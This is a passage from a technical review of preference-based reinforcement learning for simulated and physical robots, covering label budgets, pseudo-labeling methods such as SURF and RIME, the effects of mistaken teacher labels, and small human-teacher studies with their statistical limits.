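*PB$^2$* (2025) uses budgets of only 4 to 20 labels for navigation in a plane and a simple maze. In these tasks, the teacher has to convey where the robot should go, which takes far less information than conveying how to coordinate several joints.

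#### The recorded behavior

The dataset can matter more than the number of labels. With 500 labels on a Walker-walk dataset from a policy that was learning to walk, LiRE reached a return of 822, close to the 840 obtained with the true reward. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested LiRE on the same task with 2,000 labels, but used a dataset from a robot that explored without any task, and LiRE's return was 199.

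The exploratory data contained enough information to learn to walk, since another method reached 824 using true rewards. But the data may have been too difficult for the algorithm that trained LiRE's policy, whatever reward it used. The main comparison doesn't include that algorithm with the true reward, so the drop can't be attributed to the reward model alone.

#### Which pairs the teacher sees

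Choosing better questions can save as many labels as learning from unlabeled pairs. *SENIOR* (2025) combines a new way to select pairs with exploration guided by the teacher's preferences. With 250 labels, it succeeded almost every time on Door Lock, where competing methods needed 1,000 or more. Some of those methods did not improve steadily with more labels, which the paper attributes to unhelpful questions.

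Requesting labels for the pairs on which reward models disagree, as PEBBLE and SURF do, is not reliably better than choosing pairs at random. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, an offline method that selects pairs this way averaged 43 percent success with 500 labels, compared with 40 percent for the standard model. With 1,000 labels, it did slightly worse than the standard model. Adding the same selection rule to LiRE improved results on two tasks and worsened them on a third, possibly because the rule selected too many similar clips that were hard to tell apart.

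#### Online or offline

The successful experiments with the fewest labels in the table are all offline, where the dataset often already contains good attempts and the reward model only has to make the policy favor them over the bad ones. In online learning, the reward model has to guide the robot toward behavior that hasn't been recorded yet, and the teacher's early answers are about clumsy attempts that soon become irrelevant.

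Online learning also spreads the labels over time. With 100 labels on Walker-walk, SURF collects ten in each of ten sessions. Later labels can correct earlier mistakes, but the first policy update relies on only ten. A method that works with ten labels offline may therefore fail with ten online, and vice versa.

#### What the unlabeled behavior adds

Luu and colleagues report results with correct labels for the whole unlabeled pool, which show the most that pseudo-labels could add. On Door Open, correct labels raised success from 36.8 to 90.4 percent, and SURF achieved 70 percent of that gain. On Plate Slide, SURF achieved only 17 percent of the possible gain, while VOTP achieved 90 percent. The pool was the same size in both tasks, so the number of unlabeled pairs alone is a poor guide to how many teacher labels they can replace.

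Pretraining on unlabeled behavior can also reduce the number of labels needed. Yang and colleagues used unlabeled behavior to train a network that predicts which states the robot will visit later, along with a family of policies, each selected by a short vector. They used the preference labels to find the right vector and then to fine-tune the networks, instead of training a reward model from scratch.

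With 2,000 labels on four walker tasks, this method averaged a return of 763 over five runs, while the best of five existing methods averaged 254. Without fine-tuning, when it used the labels only to select the vector, it averaged 533. In a separate test on four tasks with a four-legged robot, cutting the number of labels from 2,000 to 200 reduced performance by only about 10 percent.

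## What mistaken labels do in simulation

Almost all of the label budgets above assume a teacher who never makes mistakes. Wrong answers are a particular risk for semi-supervised methods, because the reward model trained on them then labels thousands of other pairs.

### Five imperfect teachers

In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues built five simulated teachers by changing the error-free scripted teacher in one respect at a time.

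| Teacher | Behavior |
|---|---|
| Random | Usually picks the better segment, but errs more often when the two are close |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time, however clear the difference |
| Skipping | Declines to answer when both segments earn too little reward |
| Undecided | Answers "equal" when the two sums are close |
| Short-sighted | Gives more weight to the end of each segment |

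The random and short-sighted teachers use the same formula. If $r_t^0$ and $r_t^1$ are the ground-truth rewards at step $t$ of two segments of length $H$, the teacher prefers the second with probability

$$P=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}(r_t^1-r_t^0)\right)}.$$

A teacher with $\beta=0$ guesses, and one with a very large $\beta$ always picks the segment with the larger sum. The random teacher has $\beta=1$. The short-sighted teacher has $\gamma=0.9$, which puts about 65 percent of the weight on the last ten steps of a 50-step segment.

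The random and mistaken teachers err on different pairs. Suppose one walker averages a reward of 0.62 per step and another 0.60, so their sums over 50 steps differ by 1. The random teacher picks the worse walker 27 percent of the time, but almost never does if the sums differ by 10. The mistaken teacher errs 10 percent of the time in both cases, so it sometimes prefers a walker that falls to one that walks.

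Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and an on-policy method on four tasks, with ten runs each. Both learned fairly well from the error-free, skipping and undecided teachers, but often did poorly with the random and mistaken ones. On Quadruped-walk, the teachers that skipped questions or answered "equal" worked better than the one that answered every question without error.

In later experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the damage from 10 percent wrong labels depended heavily on the task. On Quadruped-walk, PEBBLE's return fell from 620 with an error-free teacher to 292 with a mistaken one, although the label budgets may have differed. On Walker-walk, it fell from 877 to 749. On Button Press, success fell only from 100 to 93 percent, but with 20 percent wrong labels it fell to 22 percent. Doubling the budget from 10,000 to 20,000 labels raised that to only 26 percent.

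Errors do so much damage because each wrong label cancels a correct one. If 30 of 100 labels are wrong, the right answer leads by only 40. The random variation hardly shrinks, so by a rough calculation, a teacher with error rate $\varepsilon$ has to give about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels as an error-free teacher. That is 1.6 times as many at 10 percent, 2.8 at 20 percent, 6 at 30 percent and 25 at 40 percent. This assumes that the reward model averages over similar pairs. A network that memorizes individual labels needs even more.

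### SURF with randomly flipped labels

Cheng and colleagues compared SURF with PEBBLE and their own method, RIME, at five error rates up to 30 percent. The table shows averages over all five rates, with ten runs at each. Locomotion scores are returns, and manipulation scores are success rates in percent.

| Task | PEBBLE | SURF | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 692 | 211 | 838 |
| Cheetah-run | 605 | 341 | 602 |
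| Quadruped-walk | 209 | 126 | 416 |
| Button Press | 50 | 43 | 86 |
| Sweep Into | 19 | 16 | 52 |
| Hammer | 26 | 11 | 42 |

SURF scored below PEBBLE on all six tasks, though the differences on Button Press and Sweep Into are small compared with standard deviations of 23 to 30 points. RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net, two other methods designed to need fewer labels, also scored below PEBBLE on every task. Neither uses pseudo-labels, so pseudo-labels can't be the only reason that such methods perform poorly when some labels are wrong.

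The experiment has two limitations. First, Cheng and colleagues increased the number of labels along with the error rate, from 500 to 1,000 on Walker-walk and from 20,000 to as many as 80,000 on Hammer. Every method received the same number, but most of these label counts are far larger than SURF was designed for. Second, they tuned one of RUNE's settings for each task but used the same SURF settings at every error rate, including the thresholds of 0.99 and 0.999 that Park and colleagues had chosen for error-free labels.

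On Cheetah-run, SURF also did worse than PEBBLE in Metcalf and colleagues' experiments with error-free labels, so wrong labels probably explain only part of its deficit there. On Walker-walk, SURF did slightly better than PEBBLE with 500 correct labels, so label errors are a much more likely cause of its collapse on that task.

#### A re-test with fixed budgets

In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) ran the same methods with the same number of labels at every error rate. The table shows average returns over five runs with randomly flipped labels. The manipulation scores are also returns, so they include partial credit.

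| Task | PEBBLE, 10% wrong | SURF, 10% | RIME, 10% | PEBBLE, 30% wrong | SURF, 30% | RIME, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 864 | 716 | 848 | 535 | 93 | 363 |
| Cheetah-run | 635 | 396 | 652 | 466 | 201 | 473 |
| Quadruped-walk | 268 | 201 | 575 | 130 | 105 | 313 |
| Button Press | 2,216 | 2,790 | 3,806 | 259 | 709 | 2,782 |
| Sweep Into | 850 | 1,432 | 3,467 | 115 | 179 | 1,718 |
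| Hammer | 2,478 | 2,080 | 4,058 | 437 | 1,016 | 2,391 |

SURF again did worse than PEBBLE on locomotion. On Walker-walk, it reached 83 percent of PEBBLE's return when 10 percent of the labels were wrong, and 17 percent when 30 percent were wrong. The gap also widened on Cheetah-run, as we would expect if pseudo-labels multiply the teacher's mistakes.

On manipulation tasks, however, SURF outperformed PEBBLE in five of the six comparisons in the table. These tasks had at least 20,000 labels, compared with 1,000 to 4,000 for locomotion. With that many labels, the reward model may average out enough of the errors to make its pseudo-labels more accurate than the teacher's answers. But Cheng and colleagues also used large budgets and found no advantage for SURF, so this explanation needs a direct test.

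### Confidence above the teacher's accuracy

SURF's confidence threshold is hard to justify when the teacher flips labels at random. If the error rate is $\varepsilon$, the label for any pair names the better segment with probability $1-\varepsilon$, however obvious the difference. When the model gives the better segment a probability of $p$, its expected loss is

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\ln p-\varepsilon\ln(1-p),$$

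which is lowest at $p=1-\varepsilon$. With 10 percent errors, a model that predicts the teacher's labels with calibrated probabilities therefore never goes above 0.9. No pair would pass SURF's threshold of 0.99, and SURF would train on no pseudo-labels. Any pair that does pass must come from an overconfident model.

This overconfidence is likely when labels are scarce, because a network can memorize wrong labels as firmly as correct ones. It may then assign the same wrong pseudo-label to similar unlabeled pairs.

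A model can be overconfident about the teacher's labels and still rank behaviors correctly, though. If it ranked every pair correctly, it would agree with this teacher only 90 percent of the time, but all of its pseudo-labels would be correct.

The Bradley-Terry model also does not cap its probabilities at $1-\varepsilon$, because differences in reward add up. For example, if a teacher prefers a clip of a limp to one of a fall 90 percent of the time, and a clip of a walk to the limp 90 percent of the time, each difference in reward should be 2.2. The difference between the walk and the fall is then 4.4, which gives the walk a 0.988 probability of winning. The teacher would still prefer the walk to the fall only 90 percent of the time, so no set of rewards fits all three comparisons. If each comparison has the same number of labels, the best fit gives probabilities of 0.84 for each of the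 first two and 0.96 for the walk over the fall.

With more kinds of behavior, the easiest pairs can pass the threshold even if the model has memorized nothing. Suppose a model must give ten behaviors evenly spaced rewards, and the teacher compares every pair equally often. If 10 percent of the labels are wrong, the best-fitting model gives a probability of 0.992 that the best behavior is preferred to the worst, and this pseudo-label is correct. With 30 percent errors, the probability is only 0.83. Pseudo-labels accepted at 0.99 may therefore be sound when errors are rare, but at 30 percent they suggest that the network has memorized its labels. Researchers could check this in a simulator by measuring the accuracy of the accepted pseudo-labels at each error rate.

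### Mistakes only on close pairs

The ceiling disappears when the teacher mislabels only closely matched pairs, as the simulated teacher of Mu and colleagues does, because a model can then be justifiably certain about the easy pairs.

The "error rate" in these experiments sets how close two episodes' returns must be before the teacher guesses, so it is not the share of wrong labels. At the 30 percent setting, the teacher guessed so often on pairs chosen by disagreement between reward networks that about 32 to 38 percent of all labels would be wrong. That is more than in Cheng and colleagues' main experiments, but SURF's cropping and pseudo-labels together still improved PEBBLE, so the share of wrong labels is a poor guide to the harm they do.

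Mu and colleagues' own method, S-EPOA, keeps both of SURF's techniques but is designed to ask questions the teacher can answer. Before any labeling, the robot learns a range of distinct skills. A network then estimates the total learned reward each skill would earn. S-EPOA prioritizes pairs whose skills differ widely in this estimate and on which its reward networks disagree. With this selection, the share of pairs the teacher could tell apart rose from 24 to 46 percent on Walker-run, but only from 25 to 29 percent on Quadruped-run.

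In the milder 20 percent setting, S-EPOA outperformed PEBBLE, SURF, RUNE and RIME on three manipulation tasks. In the 30 percent setting, its return was 444 with 500 labels and 507 with 2,000, compared with 404 and 488 for SURF. With 500 labels, the gap between the two methods was smaller than the variation between SURF's runs, so better questions improved only modestly on SURF, which already coped with the mistaken labels.

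### Unlabeled data and a different loss

Kang and colleagues varied both the number of labels and the strength of the teacher's mistakes on Walker-walk. Reducing the number of labels hurt PEBBLE's performance more than making the labels less reliable. STRAPPER did better than PEBBLE even with few labels and many mistakes. Kang and colleagues took this as evidence that unlabeled segments can counteract errors in preferences.

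STRAPPER's peer regularization, which comes from a loss designed for partly wrong labels, is a more likely explanation for its more stable training than unlabeled data alone. In the same experiments, confident pseudo-labels alone, plain consistency regularization and Noisy Student also used unlabeled pairs, but their training remained unstable. Peer regularization had reduced performance on this task when every label was correct, so whether to use it may depend on how reliable the teacher is. One locomotion task is too little evidence to say at what error rate it starts to help.

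### How RIME filters the teacher's answers

RIME uses the reward model to decide which of the teacher's labels to treat as correct. For each label, it computes the cross-entropy loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the teacher's answer.

Cheng and colleagues show that this can separate correct labels from wrong ones if the model is already good enough. Suppose the loss on every correct label is at most $\rho$. The model then gives each correct answer a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$, so a flipped label has a loss of at least

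$$-\ln(1-e^{-\rho})\approx-\ln\rho+\frac{\rho}{2}.$$

If every correct label has a loss below $\rho=0.1$, every flipped label has a loss above 2.35. But if the model is undecided about even one correct label, $\rho$ is at least 0.69 and the two ranges meet.

Since nobody knows which labels are correct, RIME estimates $\rho$ from the largest loss among the labels it used in the previous update. It also adds a margin to avoid discarding correct labels for unfamiliar behavior. The margin is proportional to the standard deviation of the losses and shrinks during training. RIME then treats each label in one of three ways:

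- It keeps the label if the loss is below the cutoff.
- It ignores the label if the loss is above the cutoff but no more than 6.9.
- It reverses the label if the loss is above 6.9, which means that the model gives the teacher's answer a probability below 0.001.

The reversal is itself a kind of pseudo-labeling. It requires the same confidence as SURF's stricter threshold, 0.999, but applies only to pairs where the model contradicts the teacher. The filter is also prone to confirmation bias. By the end of training on Button Press, the cutoff had fallen to 0.711, so RIME discarded any label to which the model gave a probability below 0.49, which included almost every label that disagreed with the model's ranking.

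#### The warm start

A filter that relies on the reward model needs that model to be reasonable from the start. PEBBLE's reward model starts with random weights, and the policy often loses what it learned during exploration when it starts following the learned reward. RIME therefore trains the reward model during exploration to predict the artificial exploration reward. It also keeps the network that estimates future rewards, which PEBBLE resets.

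The table shows how each part contributed over five runs. Walker-walk scores are returns and Button Press scores are success rates in percent.

| Parts used | Walker-walk, 10% wrong | Walker-walk, 30% | Button Press, 10% | Button Press, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (PEBBLE) | 749 | 431 | 93 | 22 |
| Warm start | 821 | 483 | 93 | 26 |
| Filter and reversal | 688 | 457 | 97 | 65 |
| Warm start and reversal | 886 | 492 | 90 | 35 |
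| Warm start and filter | 842 | 693 | 97 | 51 |
| All three | 909 | 741 | 100 | 80 |

On Button Press, with 20,000 labels and 30 percent of them wrong, filtering and reversing labels without a warm start nearly tripled PEBBLE's success rate. On Walker-walk, with only 500 labels, the same methods did little when 30 percent were wrong and seemed to hurt when 10 percent were wrong. Adding a warm start made filtering much more useful on this task.

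RIME still needs more labels when some of them are wrong. On Hammer, with 20,000 labels and 30 percent errors, it succeeded only 2 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for PEBBLE. Doubling RIME's labels on Walker-walk at the same error rate raised its return from 493 to 741. With 45 percent errors, even 10,000 labels gave a return of only 313. By the rough calculation above, learning at that error rate takes about 100 times as many labels as learning from an error-free teacher.

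Simpler defenses also helped, but less than RIME. With 30 percent of the labels wrong, ignoring up to 30 percent of the labels, those with the highest losses, raised PEBBLE's success on Hammer from 9 to 38 percent, while RIME reached 59 percent with the same 80,000 labels. Softening all the labels, which helped STAR when labels were scarce but correct, didn't help here or in B-Pref, because a softened wrong label is less extreme but still favors the wrong segment.

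In the re-test with fixed budgets, RIME did much better than PEBBLE on manipulation tasks and Quadruped-walk, and about as well on Cheetah-run. On Walker-walk with 30 percent of labels wrong, RIME's return was 363, below PEBBLE's 535 and half of what Cheng and colleagues had measured for RIME.

### Mistakes that follow a pattern

If a teacher's mistakes follow a pattern, they can support each other, just as wrong pseudo-labels can, and may be harder to filter out than random flips. Li and colleagues call such mistakes feature-dependent noise and simulated several forms:

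- Similarity errors affect segments that are close together, measured either on the raw states and actions or on vectors from a compression network.
- Magnitude errors depend on how much two segments differ in motor torque or, for the robot arm, in gripper movement.
- Margin errors affect the pairs that the current reward model rates as most nearly equal.
- Hybrid errors combine margin errors with one of the other kinds.

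They tested RIME and three methods without a filter: PEBBLE, RUNE and SURF. Pseudo-labeling was therefore part of the comparison.

RIME's filter can fail on margin errors. When the model rates a pair as equal, a correct label and a wrong one have the same loss, 0.69, so the filter can't separate them. On Cheetah-run with 40 percent errors, RIME's return was 309 with random flips but only 2 with margin errors, where PEBBLE reached 188. The model may have learned the wrong ranking from these errors, and RIME may then have discarded correct labels that contradicted it.

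In Li and colleagues' margin test, the teacher mislabels every one of the closest pairs, whereas a confused person would probably get some of them right. This makes it harsher than Mu and colleagues' teacher, which guesses on close pairs and is right half the time.

#### Did methods without a filter really do better?

Li and colleagues concluded that methods without a filter can outperform RIME in most settings, but their tables of final returns are more mixed. Of the 84 locomotion settings with patterned mistakes, RIME had the highest return of the four methods in 39 (20 of 28 on Quadruped-walk, 15 on Walker-walk and 4 on Cheetah-run). At least one of the three methods without a filter beat it in just over half the settings, but this compares RIME with the best of the three. PEBBLE by itself beat RIME in 30 of the 84 locomotion settings, and in 9 of the 48 manipulation settings where both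 methods were tested with the same patterned mistakes.

They also described SURF as often the worst of the four and suggested that its pseudo-labels amplify the teacher's errors. That fits the locomotion results, where SURF had a higher return than PEBBLE in only 19 of 96 settings, including those with random flips, but on manipulation it did so in 62 of 96. Each setting had only five runs, so many individual differences are probably due to chance, but the contrast between locomotion and manipulation is large.

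#### Knowing what kind of mistake to expect

The pattern of mistakes can matter more than their number. Li and colleagues used a small vision-language model to label pairs of images from a simple task, balancing a pole on a cart. It mislabeled 46 percent of pairs, mostly when the two images looked nearly alike. The resulting policy still earned a return of −201, where values closer to zero are better. With the same share of labels flipped at random, the return was −2,237.

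A simpler defense is also possible when the pattern of errors is known. When the simulated teacher mislabeled similar segments on Walker-walk, Li and colleagues discarded the labels for the most similar pairs. If they knew the error rate and discarded that share of the labels, this consistently improved on RIME. If they didn't know it, discarding half the labels still helped at error rates of 30 and 40 percent. In practice, someone would first have to find out which pairs a teacher tends to get wrong.

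When several teachers provide labels, knowing who gave each answer can be enough to correct for mistaken ones. The method of Hosseini and colleagues multiplies the predicted difference in reward by a learned trust value for each teacher. If the value is near zero, the teacher's answers have little effect, and if it is negative, they are reversed. In tests with ten simulated teachers and no robot, the method learned the correct ranking about 99 percent of the time when reliable teachers outnumbered those who always preferred the worse segment. When reliable teachers were in the minority, it assigned positive trust values to the wrong group and learned the reward backwards.

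## Tests with human teachers

Park and colleagues tested SURF only with scripted teachers, as Kang and colleagues did with STRAPPER. Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 preference-learning studies from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half included tests with people other than the authors. Of those that did, only 41 percent included non-experts.

Two offline comparisons combined pseudo-labels with human labels. LEASE improved performance slightly on average in locomotion, while SURF did much worse than training on the human labels alone on a hopping dataset. Neither comparison tested pseudo-labels online, where a person judges new behavior as the robot learns.

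### A crowd against a program

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated walker to stand, walk and run, once with crowd labels and once with labels from a scripted teacher. Each run used 1,000 labels, collected in ten rounds. In every round, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs, choosing "first", "second", "equal" or "cannot tell". The most common answer became the label, unless it was "cannot tell", in which case the researchers discarded the pair.

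Both kinds of run used REED, so the reward model also learned to predict the next state from unlabeled behavior. The study therefore tests one semi-supervised method with human teachers, but it does not include runs without REED for comparison, and it does not use pseudo-labels.

These human labels are also close to a best case, because they come from many people whose answers can be put to a majority vote, which isn't possible for someone training a robot alone. In all, 2,033 people gave about 280,000 answers. If each person picks the better clip 60 percent of the time, independently of the others, a majority of 50 people picks it about 90 percent of the time.

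The table shows average scores over ten runs. A score of 1 means the policy earned as much ground-truth reward as one trained directly on that reward. The early scores come from policies trained for 20,000 steps on the first round of labels. The late scores cover all training after the last round.

| Task | Crowd and program agreed, first round | Early score, crowd | Early score, program | Late score, crowd | Late score, program |
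|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 75% | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 58% | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The crowd's early advantage probably comes from answering "equal" more often. The crowd often gave that answer when two untrained walkers flailed on the ground, but the scripted teacher never did, because one walker almost always had a slightly higher total reward. This fits the results from B-Pref, where a teacher that called close pairs equal worked better on Quadruped-walk than one that always picked a winner.

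Ties also lower the agreement figures because every tie from the crowd counts as a mismatch, so the 58 percent for running doesn't mean that the crowd preferred the worse runner in the other 42 percent of pairs. Metcalf and colleagues concluded from the running scores that policies can perform alike even when the labels often differ. The scores are weak evidence for this, because a policy trained on the true reward has probably learned little about running so early and is easy to match.

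Up to the last round, the two sources of labels gave nearly equal scores. A gap opened afterward and was widest for standing, the easiest of the three tasks. Metcalf and colleagues suggested that people can no longer guide the policy once the clips look similar to the target behavior.

In the same study, Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. This complicates the explanation that the clips became harder to judge, because people should then have agreed less. They may instead have agreed on a way of standing that earns less of the benchmark's reward.

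The benchmark can also fail to measure a difference that people would notice. The policy trained to "walk" on the crowd's labels ran instead, with both feet off the ground at once. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) note in *Residual Reward Models* that the walking reward stops rising at the target speed and does not fall above it, so the policy loses no reward by running.

#### Keeping only the labels people agreed on

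One way to clean up crowd labels is to keep only the pairs with the most agreement. Metcalf and colleagues tested this on the 173 usable pairs from the first round by training on the 100 with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest, or 100 chosen at random.

| Task | 100 random pairs | 100 pairs with most agreement | 100 pairs with least agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
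| Walk | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Run | 1.01 | 1.08 | 0.87 |

Low-agreement labels performed worst in all three tasks, but high-agreement labels did worse than random ones in two of them. Selecting by agreement works much like SURF's confidence threshold, with the crowd's votes in place of the model's probability. It removes doubtful labels but also favors easy pairs, which may be less informative for the reward model. The two selected sets shared 27 pairs, so the difference between truly clear and doubtful pairs could be larger than the table shows.

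### Error or a different goal?

Cheng and colleagues recruited five students with no background in robotics and told them only that a simulated hopping robot should learn to do backflips. Each student trained one robot with RIME, which filters suspicious labels, and one with PEBBLE. The program shuffled the clips from both runs, so the students didn't know which method each clip came from. With 100 labels per method, RIME clearly outperformed PEBBLE and produced several backflips in a row.

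Nearly 40 percent of the students' labels disagreed with a reward formula that experts had written for backflips. If these errors had been random flips, 100 such labels would be worth about four correct ones by the rough calculation used earlier. RIME also performed poorly on Cheetah-run when 40 percent of labels were randomly flipped, with a return of 247 from 1,000 labels and only 393 from 10,000. It would be surprising if it could learn backflips from 100 labels that were just as unreliable.

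The students' mistakes were therefore probably not spread evenly. Suppose that, out of 100 pairs, they guessed on 80 in which both backflips looked equally good and answered the other 20 correctly. They would get about 40 wrong, all of them on the close pairs. They may also have valued something in a backflip that the experts' formula doesn't measure. We can't tell from the overall error rate which explanation is right.

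In a 2026 analysis, Yang and colleagues found even more disagreement. They checked human labels for two recorded datasets from the Adroit task set, both of a simulated hand manipulating a pen. The labels contradicted the ground-truth reward for 60 percent of the pairs in one dataset and 55 percent in the other. Yang and colleagues describe these labels as exceptionally noisy.

Random guesses would contradict the reward formula about 50 percent of the time. In a set of 100 guesses, the chance of 55 or more contradictions is 18 percent, and the chance of 60 or more is 3 percent. If the rates above 50 percent are not due to chance or to how ties were counted, people must have used a criterion that often conflicts with the formula. For example, someone might prefer slow, steady handling when the formula gives more reward for turning the pen quickly.

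Some policies trained on these labels still scored well under the formula. Yang and colleagues' method scored 70 on the first dataset and 89 on the second, and DPPO, which learns a policy from preferences without a reward model, scored 76 and 75. LiRE scored only 5 and 14. If the labels favored the wrong behavior, following them closely should have lowered the scores. The two successful methods may have learned most of their skill from the recorded behavior, which Yang and colleagues' method also imitated directly on this task. A run with random labels would show how much the human answers contributed.

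Whether pseudo-labels help or hurt depends on why the teacher disagrees with the benchmark. If the teacher made a mistake, pseudo-labels can copy it to many more pairs. If the teacher wants something other than what the benchmark rewards, pseudo-labels spread the teacher's actual goal, but this is scored as a failure on the benchmark.

Researchers could distinguish guesses from different goals by showing a person the same pair of clips twice, with the positions swapped the second time. People who are guessing will often change their answer, while people with a different goal should choose the same clip again. Researchers could also ask the people who provided the labels to compare the finished policies, so that the score doesn't depend on the formula.

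### Pairs that people cannot tell apart

A scripted teacher can distinguish two walkers with total rewards of 37.2 and 37.1, but a person watching two short clips can't. In the crowd study, people rejected up to 27 of the 200 pairs in a round because most couldn't tell which was better. Most of the remaining pairs in the first round produced only a weak preference.

PEBBLE and SURF often request labels for such pairs because they select pairs on which their reward networks disagree. If people could tell apart no larger a share of these pairs than the simulated teacher in Mu and colleagues' experiments, at most 36 of 100 labels would reflect informed choices.

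A person who can't decide between two segments may skip the pair, label it "equal" or guess. Skipping takes time but adds no wrong label. An "equal" label trains the reward model to predict similar total rewards for the two segments. If the model gives one segment a 0.99 probability of being preferred, the loss on an "equal" label is 2.31, compared with a minimum of 0.69, so training pulls the probability back below SURF's threshold.

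When a teacher guesses between two clips that seem equally good, the label trains the reward model to score one above the other. Over many similar pairs, guesses in both directions cancel out, but with few labels the model can memorize a single guess, and SURF may then repeat it in pseudo-labels for similar pairs. SURF also never assigns the label "equal", so its pseudo-labels can't extend the teacher's ties to unlabeled pairs. Interfaces that discourage ties are therefore risky for this kind of method, even though they produce more usable answers per hour.

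### A robot arm with five and ten labels

Luu and colleagues tested VOTP, which labels clips by their visual similarity to labeled ones, on a physical Sawyer arm. The arm had to lift a banana from a plate in one task and pull open a drawer in the other. For each task, they recorded several dozen remote-controlled attempts, about half of them successful. A person then compared short clips from these recordings, giving 5 labels for the banana and 10 for the drawer. VOTP added pseudo-labels from 2,000 unlabeled pairs for the banana and 3,000 for the drawer.

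| Method | Lift Banana | Drawer Open |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the recordings | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Human labels only | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Human labels and VOTP's pseudo-labels | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The learned rewards suggest why the pseudo-labels might have helped. Both reward models gave reasonable rewards to a successful attempt at lifting the banana. On a failed attempt, the model trained on five labels alone gave high rewards during the second half, while VOTP's model kept them low. In one recorded trial, the policy trained on labels alone grasped the banana but let go without lifting it.

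VOTP also used a stricter threshold on the robot than in simulation, 0.6 instead of at most 0.45. Five labels provide ten labeled clips, five winners and five losers. If the algorithm matches one unlabeled pair at a time and finds the exact transport plan, it matches five of the labeled clips to each clip in the pair. The pair then passes the threshold only if at least four of the five labeled clips matched to one of its clips are winners.

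One wrong answer from the person swaps a winner with a loser, so it changes the count of winners by at most one. If the mistake were corrected, an accepted pseudo-label would still have at least three winners out of five. A single mistake can therefore remove a pseudo-label or let a weak one through, but it can't reverse one that passes. This is less exact with VOTP's faster approximation of the transport plan, and the argument doesn't apply to a clip that only looks like a good one.

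#### What ten episodes can show

Ten episodes per policy are too few to establish that the pseudo-labels helped. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate is 44 to 97 percent with 8 successes in 10 and 19 to 81 percent with 5 in 10, so the two intervals overlap for most of their length.

If both policies actually succeeded 65 percent of the time, one would still beat the other by at least three episodes in about a quarter of tests with ten episodes per policy. Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, gives a p-value of 0.35 for the banana and 0.65 for the drawer. Pooling the two tasks gives 15 successes in 20 against 10 in 20 and a p-value of 0.19, still well above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

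A test would need about 40 episodes per policy to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between 80 and 50 percent, and about 90 per policy for a difference between 70 and 50 percent. The result would still apply to only one set of labels. With just five labels, choosing different pairs could produce a very different reward model, so a convincing test would also repeat the labeling and training several times.

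The robot results agree with VOTP's much larger simulated experiments, which makes them more believable. They also show that the whole procedure can run on real camera images with a person's answers, but they can't show how large the benefit is.

### Sixteen people and two simple tasks

Muslimani and Taylor tested SDP with 16 participants. SDP first trains the reward model to give low rewards to random behavior. Seven participants used 40 labels to teach a simulated pendulum to swing up, and 12 used 48 labels to teach a cart to swing up and balance a pole. Some did both tasks. Each participant gave labels for one run of PEBBLE and one of PEBBLE with SDP.

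In both tasks, SDP significantly improved either the final result or the speed of learning. On the cart task, it performed about as well with human teachers as with a simulated one. This is better statistical evidence than the robot test because the comparison covers several people and separate training runs. But Muslimani and Taylor chose these tasks because a policy can learn them from few labels, which kept the sessions short. Twelve of the participants also had a background in AI or machine learning. Results did not differ significantly by age, gender or education, but some of these groups had only three members, so only a very large difference could have been detected.

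The result says little about SURF, because a confused teacher can corrupt SURF's pseudo-labels but not SDP's, which exist before the first answer.

The study also shows that the number of labels can be a poor measure of a person's time. At four seconds per comparison, the 96 answers for the two runs on the cart task take less than seven minutes, but each session lasted 60 to 90 minutes. Halving the number of labels would have saved each teacher about three minutes. Cheng and colleagues' students similarly spent about 5 minutes labeling and 15 waiting for the robot to train. In online learning, a method that needs fewer feedback sessions or trains faster may save people more time than one that needs fewer labels. Offline learning avoids most of the waiting, because a person can answer all the questions in one sitting.

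### Four hundred human labels on Window Open

Cao and colleagues ran the human test closest to SURF's original experiments. Five volunteers used the arrow keys to choose between two clips from Window Open. They answered 20 questions every 10,000 steps for the first 200,000 steps, with a limit of 400 labels. PEBBLE performed poorly with so few labels, while Cao and colleagues' method learned faster and succeeded more often, averaged over five runs.

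Their method starts with a rough reward written in advance, here the gripper's closeness to the window's handle, and trains a network on the preferences, without pseudo-labels, to correct it. The rough reward guides the robot to the handle before the volunteers have taught it anything, which gives them more useful behavior to compare.

PEBBLE's difficulty is not clear evidence that human labels are worse than scripted ones, because Park and colleagues had already found that PEBBLE did poorly on Window Open with 400 scripted labels, while SURF matched a policy trained on the true reward. The volunteers also saw each segment's total reward above its animation, as a soft reference. If this was the benchmark's reward, which Cao and colleagues don't specify, a volunteer could have reproduced the scripted labels by choosing the larger number. The volunteers' labels may therefore have been less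 noisy than those of the students who judged backflips. But they were told to avoid ties, which encourages guessing on close pairs.

Cao and colleagues did not test SURF with the volunteers. In scripted tests, they combined it with their rough reward, using 2,000 labels for Button Press and 5,000 for Sweep Into, and the combination did better than SURF alone. It is still unknown whether SURF would keep its advantage over PEBBLE with 400 human labels on Window Open.

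A direct test would not take very long. Each volunteer could train one robot with PEBBLE and one with SURF. The clips would be shuffled, as in Cheng and colleagues' study, the reward totals would be hidden, and volunteers could answer "equal". At four seconds each, 800 comparisons would take 53 minutes, plus waiting time. Window Open would suit this test because its score depends on whether the window opens, not on whether the volunteers agree with a reward formula.
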